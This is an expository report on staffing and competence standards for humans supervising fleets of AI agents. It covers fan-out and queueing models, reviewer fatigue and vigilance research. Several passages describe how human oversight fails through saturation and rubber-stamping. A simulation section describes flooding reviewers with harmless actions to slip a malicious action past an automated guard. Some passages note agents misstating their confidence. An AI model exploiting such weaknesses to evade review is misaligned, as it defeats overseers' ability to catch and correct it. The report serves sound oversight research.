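# Competence standards for people who remotely supervise many AI agents

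## What a remote supervisor of AI agents does

A remote supervisor of AI agents oversees automated systems from a distance by watching them, answering their requests for help, or stopping and redirecting them when something goes wrong. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little step-by-step instruction. Examples include self-driving taxis, delivery drones, and programs that write and run code for a developer. One person often supervises several agents at once, and the agents that one person or team is responsible for make up a fleet.

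The work varies considerably by industry. At Waymo, the robotaxi company, a remote assistant waits at a screen until a car sends a question, for example when roadworks have closed a lane and the driving software cannot find a way past. The assistant replies, and the car continues to drive itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the reply as advice that the software may use or reject, and adds that assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

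At Wing, a drone-delivery company, a pilot sits in an office with a map of flights that may be several states away. When the company was opening its first control rooms, Blanks explained in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that the pilot has no joystick or camera view. The aircraft plan their own routes and run their own health checks. The pilot watches the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system, and responds to alerts. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, a worker on the ground moves it.

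A software developer can become a supervisor of AI agents without changing jobs. The developer gives one coding agent a bug to fix, sets another to writing tests, and plans a task for a third while those two run. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use such agents on their own projects. One described a similar routine of instructing an agent, then using the wait to plan and give more instructions. Another spent the wait on other work or on YouTube.

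### Forms of supervision

In the strictest form of supervision, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Coding agents commonly worked this way, pausing before running a command until the developer clicked yes or no. This practice is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several subscription plans would send each action to an automated check instead. Anthropic justified the change partly on the grounds that users approved 97% of permission prompts. As the company acknowledges, most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the approval rate alone cannot show how many people had stopped reading them. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that people do scrutinise requests that give them something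 to judge.

In continuous monitoring, the agent acts freely while a person watches and steps in when needed. The Wing pilot comes closest to this, but developers seldom do it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and relied on anomalies such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this is because small tasks finish quickly and leave little to watch. That explanation may already be weaker, since the interviews date from mid-2025 and agents now run unattended for hours.

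A supervisor can also wait for an agent to ask for help, as the Waymo assistant does. This takes much less attention, but the supervisor hears only about problems the agent detects. A car that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no question. Coding agents sometimes work this way too. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of Anthropic's usage data, reported that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

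The remaining kind of oversight is reviewing finished work by reading the code, running the tests and trying out the new feature. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard more about this than about any other kind. Review comes too late to prevent an action that has already taken effect elsewhere, which is one reason developers also prepare beforehand by agreeing on a plan with the agent or listing the things it must never delete.

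Most supervisors mix these forms, and the mix determines which errors they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and therefore cannot catch an error in a low-level command.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In ordinary usage, as recorded in IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, a human in the loop supplies judgement or correction at specific decision points, while a human on the loop monitors an autonomous system and intervenes only by exception. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two more sharply by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system produces no decision, because every decision must pass through that person. With a human on the loop,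 the system carries on unless the person diverts it. A veto window, during which the system will act unless someone objects in time, looks almost the same on screen as an approval button, but doing nothing lets the system act in the first case and prevents it from acting in the second.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It calls step-by-step approval of a long-running agent "impossible by construction", which is too strong, since coding tools asked for approval at each step until recently. But the quality of such approval tends to be poor. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that an approval step provides no oversight when the person approves as a matter of routine.

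Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who has been systematically prepared and can consciously monitor and intervene to reduce risk substantially. On a strict reading, a Waymo assistant does not oversee the car's driving, because the assistant does not monitor it and the software can reject the assistant's advice. This is not necessarily a flaw in the service, since its safety may depend mainly on the driving software. But the everyday word "supervisor" covers people with very different powers. The law makes a related distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from afar in real time.

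### Supervisory control

Research on remote supervision is much older than today's AI agents, and much of it goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, examined how to operate a mechanical arm on the moon from Earth. A signal takes more than two seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers the arm directly must move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. Under supervisory control, the operator avoids these waits by sending a goal, and the machine manages its own movements until it needs another.

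By the 1980s the idea of supervisory control had spread to power plants and aircraft. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. They observed that government and industry were adopting the technology "whether or not the art and science of design are ready". Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

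The list still works as a rough job description, but it needs changes for software. Park and colleagues started from a five-stage version (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn) and asked the developers in their study to draw what they actually did. The written plan also served as the agent's instructions, so the initial teaching merged into planning. Waiting and review became separate stages. Developers often recorded what they had learned in a file of standing instructions for the agent. Developers therefore need to write good plans and judge finished products. Drone pilots, whose aircraft plan their own routes, need these skills much less.

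### Qualifications, ratio and authority

A standard for the job can set the supervisor's qualifications, supervision ratio and authority. Qualifications are the knowledge, training, testing, fitness and recent practice required to do the job. The supervision ratio is the number of agents in operation divided by the number of supervisors on duty. Authority is the formal right and the practical means to stop, overrule or redirect an agent.

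Transport companies already have rules on remote supervisors' qualifications, workload and authority. Waymo requires its assistants to hold a driving licence and to pass a review of their driving history, a criminal background check, drug tests, and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition. A separate team with its own certification deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Zipline (2026), a drone-delivery company, lists a ratio of one pilot to 100 aircraft among its operating approvals. In *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*, Zipline promised that pilots would be able to override a flight path in bad weather or when another aircraft enters the airspace.

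Coding agents often come with no competence requirement for their users, and anyone who can pay for a subscription can start. Anthropic collected usage data from about 235,000 people but said it still could not fully answer whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

None of the three parts is much use alone. Someone who has just two agents to watch but cannot stop either can only observe them. Someone who has a stop button but cannot tell a sound database change from a ruinous one will either leave the button unused or halt good work. More generally, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervention requires both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. They warn that an organisation that gives people the responsibility without the means creates an illusion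 of control.

The ratio matters because recognising an error takes time. A person who would find a fault in five minutes of reading may well miss it in thirty seconds. Software that helps a person handle more agents does not necessarily give them more control. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for running coding agents side by side in an experiment with 16 participants. Participants finished more tasks and ran more agents at once, but showed no gain in control. They knew when an agent needed them but did not always know how to steer it.

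The right ratio of agents to supervisors also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of about a third. A ratio that suits one agent may therefore not suit its next version.

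### What a ratio counts

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants only handle requests, so at a given moment each may be attending to one car or none. A "ratio" can therefore mean either the number of agents in operation per person on duty or the number of agents one person is attending to at once. Here the two could differ by a factor of forty.

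Suppose each of the 43 cars sent one request an hour. If each request took thirty seconds, the assistant would be busy for about 21 minutes of the hour. If each took three minutes, the work would come to 129 minutes, more than twice what one person can do, even though the ratio of cars to assistants would be the same. Estimates of fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working at an acceptable level, depend on quantities like these. Averages also hide demand surges, when many cars send requests at once, as can happen during a flood or power cut.

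Even a simple count of agents per supervisor is imprecise. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, and some are presumably parked or charging, so the ratio on the road is lower than 43. But the 70 people include the emergency team, whose members have other duties, and leaving them out would raise the ratio. Zipline's limit of 100 drones per pilot is a permitted maximum, not a measure of how many drones a pilot usually has in the air. The ratio for the developer who watches YouTube while five agents run is five if all running agents count, and zero if only those receiving attention do.

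### How software agents differ from vehicles

Most experience of remote supervision comes from vehicles, aircraft and control rooms. Supervising many software agents differs in several ways, so not all of that experience applies.

Software agents produce text faster than people can read it. A pilot can glance at a map to see where forty drones are and whether any has strayed, but a developer can't check forty sets of code changes that way. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues complained about the volume, and one compared an agent's code to someone else's handwriting, which is slower to read than one's own. Each correction adds more reading, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code and the developer has to read everything again. One participant read every line, while others relied on the agent's plan or passing tests instead.

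The tasks also vary far more than those of a robotaxi assistant, whose strange situations all involve traffic, so that a driving licence is at least relevant to each. The developers in the study by Park and colleagues brought faults in a trading system, a chess-analysis website, the movements of game characters and the transfer of a blog to a new database. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, attributes this variety to how the agents work. They generate a plan from a goal at runtime, so nobody can inspect the plan beforehand. A syllabus could therefore never cover everything such an agent might do. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* goes further, arguing that where code sits inside other systems, few people if any can review it in real time.

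In an emergency, a car can often pull over and a drone can land or fly home. These moves are not always safe, but engineers can design for them and supervisors can practise them. A software agent is usually easy to halt, but it is harder to deal with what it has already done, such as sending an email, making a payment or moving half a database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes restoring an agent's own state from repairing its effects on the outside world, which restoration does not change. Software mistakes are still sometimes easier to undo than physical ones, since a developer can restore yesterday's version of a file but nobody can reverse a collision. How much can be undone depends largely on whether the agent works on a private copy or has access to live systems.

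Unlike a robotaxi's remote assistant, who is not the passenger, an AI agent's supervisor may also be its user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents blur the line between user and overseer when they ask their users for approval. A developer who approves an agent's actions also wants the job done, and every check delays it.

Findings about people probably transfer best from transport to software, because human attention is limited whether the screen shows aircraft or log files. Even these findings need some caution, because developers spend so little time watching their agents. Supervision ratios transfer badly. A ratio of one person to 100 drones reflects how often those drones need a person, for how long, and what happens to them while they wait. The content of a driving or flying test hardly transfers at all, though the form might, with an examination, a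 renewal date and proof of recent practice. A transport rule that relies on stopping the agent before deciding what to do would need a supplement for software that limits in advance what the agent can do before anyone looks.

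## Models of how many agents one person can handle

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers developed a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, based on how often a robot needs attention and how long each interruption takes. Later work added the time robots spend waiting. The formula gives an upper limit, so it can show that a supervision ratio is too high, but a ratio below the limit may still be unsafe.

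### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from how much of a person's time a single robot takes up. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back. A robot that runs for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention takes up 4 minutes in every 16, or a quarter of the person's time, so the person can handle four of them. In general:

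fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same formula with a picture. While one robot runs alone for 12 minutes, the person has time for three four-minute interactions with other robots, so they can handle four robots in total. With a fifth robot, the other interactions would take 16 minutes, which is four too many.

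The same calculation applies to a coding agent that runs for 12 minutes and produces work a developer reviews in 4, which gives a fan-out of 4. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, fan-out falls to 2, even though the agent is the same. Any claim about how many agents a person can run therefore depends on an assumption about how long a good review takes.

Neglect time also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher threshold shortens neglect time, because the agent drops below it sooner. An organisation can therefore raise its calculated ratio of agents to supervisors by accepting worse work.

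Mixed fleets need a stricter test, in which each agent's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. A developer could supervise four of the 12-minute agents, but not three of them plus one that can run alone for only 6 minutes. The three may need 12 minutes of attention between them, so the fourth could be left alone for twice its neglect time.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* by having groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. That average rose to 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, and to 9.1 when the maze was also less cluttered. The on-screen controls were the same throughout.

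Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. They calculated it from the other quantities and checked whether it stayed constant across robot types, as it should if only the robots' abilities had changed. It stayed constant in the main races, but not when the robots were so fast and simple that people could not keep even one moving all the time.

Their failed first attempt to measure neglect time may be more useful to anyone setting a standard. They let robots run alone until the robots got stuck, and the resulting times were consistently too long because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around it. A vendor's figure for how long an agent can run unattended is a similar measurement and is probably too long for the same reason. Crandall (2009) later described neglect time and interaction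 time as valuable but not rich enough on their own.

### Adding the waits

The basic formula leaves no room for an agent to wait. In practice two agents can need help at once, or one can need help without the supervisor noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays as a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

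If the coding agent with the four-minute review also waits four minutes for the developer to start each review, fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5, which in practice means two agents.

To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the participants replanned when something unexpected happened. Queueing caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while participants' slowness to notice that a drone needed them caused 264 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. When the researchers put the measured waits into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on which software helped the participant.

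The 36% fall occurred with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Automation had removed much of the work, but people still noticed problems late. Another version recommended schedule changes to smooth out busy periods, but participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

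The correction is also rough because it counts some waiting time twice. When a supervisor overlooks a drone while doing nothing else, that time is lost, and it makes sense to count it against capacity. But a drone usually queues because the supervisor is busy with another one, and the formula has already counted those minutes. This matters little here because queueing was a small part of the delay, but it would matter more for a busier supervisor.

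Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles also waited longer for attention when operators were busier, and their simulation made better predictions once it included this link. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula assumes they are busy 100% of the time. Limiting this to 70% reduces the four agents in the original example to 2.8.

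### A team as a queue

Large operators can pool their supervisors, so whoever is free takes the next request. Engineers have long used queueing theory to predict waiting times for such teams. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building rules into the software that runs AI agents, applies Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, to agents that need a human decision.

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 agents, each of which asks for help once in five hours on average. Together they make 200 requests an hour. At 3 minutes each, that is ten hours of work every hour. Twelve supervisors would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, Erlang C gives a 45% chance that a request has to wait, and a mean wait of about 40 seconds across all requests. Small changes in staffing make a large difference:

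| Supervisors on duty | Agents per supervisor | Time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 11 | 91 | 91% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 83 | 83% | 40 seconds |
| 13 | 77 | 77% | 17 seconds |
| 15 | 67 | 67% | 4 seconds |

Ten supervisors have no spare time to clear the backlog left by a random cluster of requests, so the queue keeps growing. Ten look like just enough under the basic fan-out formula, which gives 101 of these agents per person (300 minutes divided by 3, plus 1).

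Whether supervisors share a pool of agents matters as much as how many supervisors there are. If each of the 12 supervisors looked after a separate group of 83 agents, the ratio would be the same, but the mean wait would be 15 minutes instead of the 40 seconds with pooling, because one person could have a long queue while a colleague sat idle. However, pooling also means that supervisors must deal with agents they haven't been following. Olsen and Goodrich note that a person who turns to a different robot must first work out its situation, and they suspect that this effort limits fan-out more than anything else. A robotaxi assistant can probably grasp a blocked lane from the camera images, but a developer who takes over a colleague's half-finished coding task may need far longer than 3 minutes, so pooling likely suits vehicles better than software agents.

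Whether a 40-second wait is acceptable depends on the action. *SARC* compares the wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action without added cost. If the wait is longer, the human decision comes too late to be effective. In the paper's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more pauses for up to ten minutes while a manager decides, and the system cancels it if the manager doesn't answer.

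### Demand surges

Suppose a shared fault triples the requests to 600 an hour. The cause might be a bad software update, or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025. Twelve people can handle at most 240 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 360 an hour. After half an hour, 180 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 45 minutes. With a ten-minute limit like the one for purchase orders, the first requests would expire about 17 minutes into the fault.

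The backlog also outlasts the fault. If requests return to 200 an hour after that half hour, the team gains on the backlog by only 40 an hour and needs four and a half hours to clear it. (If agents that are already waiting make no new requests, it takes about three.)

This surge adds only about 4% to average demand over 24 hours, so a regulator cannot use daily averages to set a safe ratio. The regulator needs to specify at least the peak demand and the longest tolerable wait.

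Staffing for the peak would take more than 30 people, who would be idle about two-thirds of the time on a normal day. Few companies will pay for that, so what agents do while they wait matters a great deal. A car parked at the kerb can wait 45 minutes and only annoy its passenger, but a car stopped in a junction needs help sooner. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models a pooled review centre, allows the penalty for delay to rise faster as the queue grows. That seems right for robotaxis, since the tenth stalled car on a street is likely to cause more trouble than the first.

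### Reviewers who tire

In the queueing calculation, the three-hundredth review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) builds on earlier work about fatigue and models a reviewer who gets worse with each request. An automated guard scores the risk of each action a coding agent proposes, lets the low-scoring ones proceed, and sends the rest to the reviewer.

In the model, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. With each request after that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th request.

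When more actions are sent to this reviewer, fewer dangerous ones get past the guard, but the reviewer is more tired when the remaining ones arrive. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending everything lets 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64%, the best share, lets 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share rises to 72%, which lets 22% through, compared with 39% when everything is sent.

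This is a simulation, not a human study. The risk scores are real outputs for 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand, but Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that curve. The failure rates are high partly because Turan picked hard cases. About two-thirds of the actions should have gone to a person or been blocked, whereas most requests in ordinary use are probably harmless. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, as a real one could by taking a break.

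The result also holds only if the guard ranks risks better than chance. If the guard chose actions at random, sending more of them to the reviewer would always help a little, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Turan's model therefore supports sending people fewer requests only where something else can sort them by risk reasonably well.

Turan's simulation gives a reason to worry about deliberate flooding, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

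Missed errors can also add to the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a process in which an AI system drafts work with almost no human effort, a person reviews it, and any error the reviewer misses may come back to the same team as a correction or complaint. A team that rushes its reviews to clear a backlog may therefore make the backlog longer.

### Saturation before any failure shows

Overload is easy to see when requests pile up in a queue, but harder to see when reviewers keep up by reading less. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this oversight saturation. Agents produce more than people can examine, reviewers come to trust the output, repeated approvals become a reflex, and over time people may lose the skill to judge the work. The report warns that this can go on long before any failure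 gets through.

If 1% of an agent's outputs contain a serious fault, a reviewer who approves 100 of them unread will be right about 99 times. Rushed reviews may even improve the usual performance figures. If the 12 supervisors in the invented fleet cut each review from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, they would be busy only 14% of the time and almost no request would wait. A manager might conclude that the team could take on more agents.

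Hiring more staff may not be enough to keep up with the review load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats that load as the number of items multiplied by the effort each takes. The load can compound, while capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of staff. The argument applies where anyone can submit more work, and the paper excludes cases such as a hospital that controls its own caseload. A robotaxi company resembles the hospital because it decides how many cars to put on the road. A software company where any developer can start another agent by typing a sentence is at greater risk of having more work than its staff can review, unless it limits how many agents may run.

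Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a maximum review load per person for each level of risk, and slow down or pause agents when the load exceeds it. The organisation would also plant known errors among the requests and compare how many of them reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when given enough time. The argument for saturation relies on research into older kinds of automation, so this test is useful for finding out whether a particular team has the problem.

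### What the models assume about agents

Crandall and colleagues wrote their formula for independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. Software agents often break this condition. Several may work on the same code, so that one bad change stalls the rest. They may also run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model presumably agree more often. Requests for help and errors that no agent reports may therefore arrive in bunches, even without an outside cause such as a power cut.

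The queueing calculation also counts only the requests that agents make, so an agent that never makes one looks ideal whether it is excellent or overconfident. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence. Foster observes that an agent may have to decide when to involve a person, so the supervisor's workload depends on the judgement the supervisor is there to check.

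An alert that directs attention to the wrong place can be worse than no alert. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot with a broken wheel. It may be best to abandon the robot, but a system that directs attention to whichever robot is making the least progress will keep bringing it back to the screen. They suggest that showing each robot in turn might work better. Some unprompted checks would serve the same purpose for a supervisor of agents, but a workload estimate that counts only agents' requests leaves out the time these checks take.

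Finally, the models assume that a person who looks at an agent's work will see what is wrong with it. Many organisations rely on the same assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people do not reliably detect by reviewing outputs.

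*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an agent. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

Timing how long reviewers take is therefore a poor way to measure interaction time. If developers are satisfied after a 4-minute review, the formula assigns each of them four agents, whether or not they found the fault. It would be better to plant faults in the work and time only the reviews that find them. If those reviews take 12 minutes, each developer can supervise at most two agents. If a developer cannot find the fault in any amount of time, supervising fewer agents will not help.

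## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention and reliance on automation

During the Second World War, trained British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch. Psychologists have studied this problem ever since. Later experiments examined a related problem, that people check an automated system too little because it is usually right. Both lines of research test the assumption, made in most capacity models, that a supervisor looking at a screen will notice what is wrong on it.

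### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo reports about 12 per half hour. At either rate, around 99 of every 100 movements were ordinary.

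Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between. Participants missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover during the watch, but those who rested returned to their starting level. Shalev calls the decline drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies report on tank crews, puts it at about 10% in the first half hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours.

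Mackworth also tried to motivate people. One group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the phone had made them worse overall. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. The phone call was both an interruption and an encouragement, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The failed warning suggests that the interruption contributed more to the improvement. Klein and Feltmate interpret the results the same way in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

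### The size and timing of the decline

Researchers call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies that used simple visual signals. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. Half the loss came within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35.

That average is uncertain because Teichner found no study that met his original standards and had to relax them. Hardly any had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so he used each study's best result from the first half hour as its starting point, which tends to exaggerate the loss. But many studies reported only averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. The losses also differed by starting level. Where people began by catching at least 90% of signals,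 Teichner's hand-drawn curve levelled off near 70%, but where they began at 30–39%, there was no decline.

The task matters at least as much as the time. Three features stand out:

- **Event rate.** This is how often anything appears that might be a signal, including all the harmless items. People detect fewer signals when events come faster, and their performance usually falls more steeply. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that this holds even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. Irregular timing makes things worse, because people cannot rest between events.
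- **Salience.** Stronger and longer-lasting signals are easier to catch, with gains up to a duration of about four seconds. In one experiment that Teichner reports, people watched for pauses in a sweeping clock hand. The losses were very large when the pauses were shortest and modest when they lasted 0.8 seconds.
- **Memory load.** Comparing an item with a remembered standard is harder to sustain than spotting a difference that is fully visible.

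Companies should count every harmless alert as part of a remote supervisor's workload, even if the supervisor can dismiss each one in a second.

How long a signal stays visible may matter even more for software. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay in view until someone responds. A faulty code change stays on the screen, but a drone's brief deviation may disappear before anyone responds. The vigilance decrement therefore probably applies more to live monitoring than to reviewing finished work, where other problems are more serious.

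### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at seeing the problem or more reluctant to report it. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate the two explanations by counting false alarms (objections to harmless items) as well as hits (correct detections).

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions by coding agents, 100 of them harmful. On a scale of how suspicious each action seems to the reviewer, harmless actions average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between these averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects.

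| Reviewer | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | Harmless actions rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84 | 143 |
| More reluctant to object | 2 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| Less able to tell the difference | 1 | 1 | 50 | 143 |

The last two reviewers catch the same number of harmful actions for different reasons. The reluctant one can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones and might respond to a change in incentives, whereas the other needs a rest or a clearer display. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that detection rate alone cannot distinguish such cases. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds that researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple reaction times.

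An organisation that counts only how many planted errors a reviewer finds would give a score of 100% to someone who rejected everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

### Why people miss rare errors

People detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. The same model can explain this without assuming fatigue or carelessness.

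Suppose the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, the best criterion is:

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With d′ still at 2, this reviewer catches 84% of harmful actions when half of all actions are harmful. The catch rate drops to 46% when 10% of actions are harmful, and to about 10% when 1% are. The reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones just as well as before, but objects less often because almost anything that looks suspicious turns out to be fine.

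An organisation that wants to detect more harmful actions has to accept more false alarms. If it persuades the reviewer that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion at 1% prevalence returns to 1 and detection to 84%. But out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer then rejects about 157 harmless ones to stop eight harmful ones, which few developers would tolerate for long.

Real people are less calculating than this imaginary reviewer, but their responses shift in the same direction. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which a row of six discs appeared every two seconds and participants looked for rows with one slightly larger disc. The share of rows containing a target ranged from 2% to 36% across conditions. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. Both tended to fall over the course of the watch, while sensitivity stayed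 the same.

Supervisors of reliable agents work at the low end of that range or below it. When an agent is improved to make fewer errors, its supervisor can therefore catch a smaller share of them. The total number of missed errors may still fall, and that total usually matters most.

### Competing explanations of the decrement

According to one family of theories, watching for signals is hard work and drains a limited supply of mental resources. The effects of event rate and memory load fit these theories well. Drivers' reports also fit well, since the drivers found it demanding and stressful to monitor a simulated partly automated car for 40 minutes. If these theories are right, watches should be short, alerts should be spaced out, and breaks should be restful.

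Another family of theories holds that watching is too dull, so attention drifts. This would explain why a phone call helped Mackworth's participants. It also fits experiments by Adams and colleagues, in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. If boredom is the problem, a supervisor needs more varied work, and a longer shift may do little harm if the work stays interesting. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and got worse from the first signal. Extra demand seems to help only up to a fairly low level.

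According to the criterion explanation, the decline results from learning. Participants often practise with frequent signals and then start a watch where signals are rare. They expect too many signals at first, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, strongly supported this explanation. The explanation implies that some of the laboratory decrement comes from how experimenters run practice sessions, and that changing people's expectations would help more than shortening their shifts.

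Much of the argument has been over whether sensitivity really falls. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman played people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than a standard they had to remember. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and people had to remember the standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found sensitivity losses across a much wider range of tasks. The average loss was 0.71 on a standardised scale.

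Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses of sensitivity were an illusion. Most people in these experiments make almost no false alarms. When they become more reluctant to respond, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely fall any further, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to look for the names of four-legged animals and gave some participants misleading words, such as the names of other animals, that produced more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these misleading words, people still became more reluctant to respond, but their sensitivity no longer fell.

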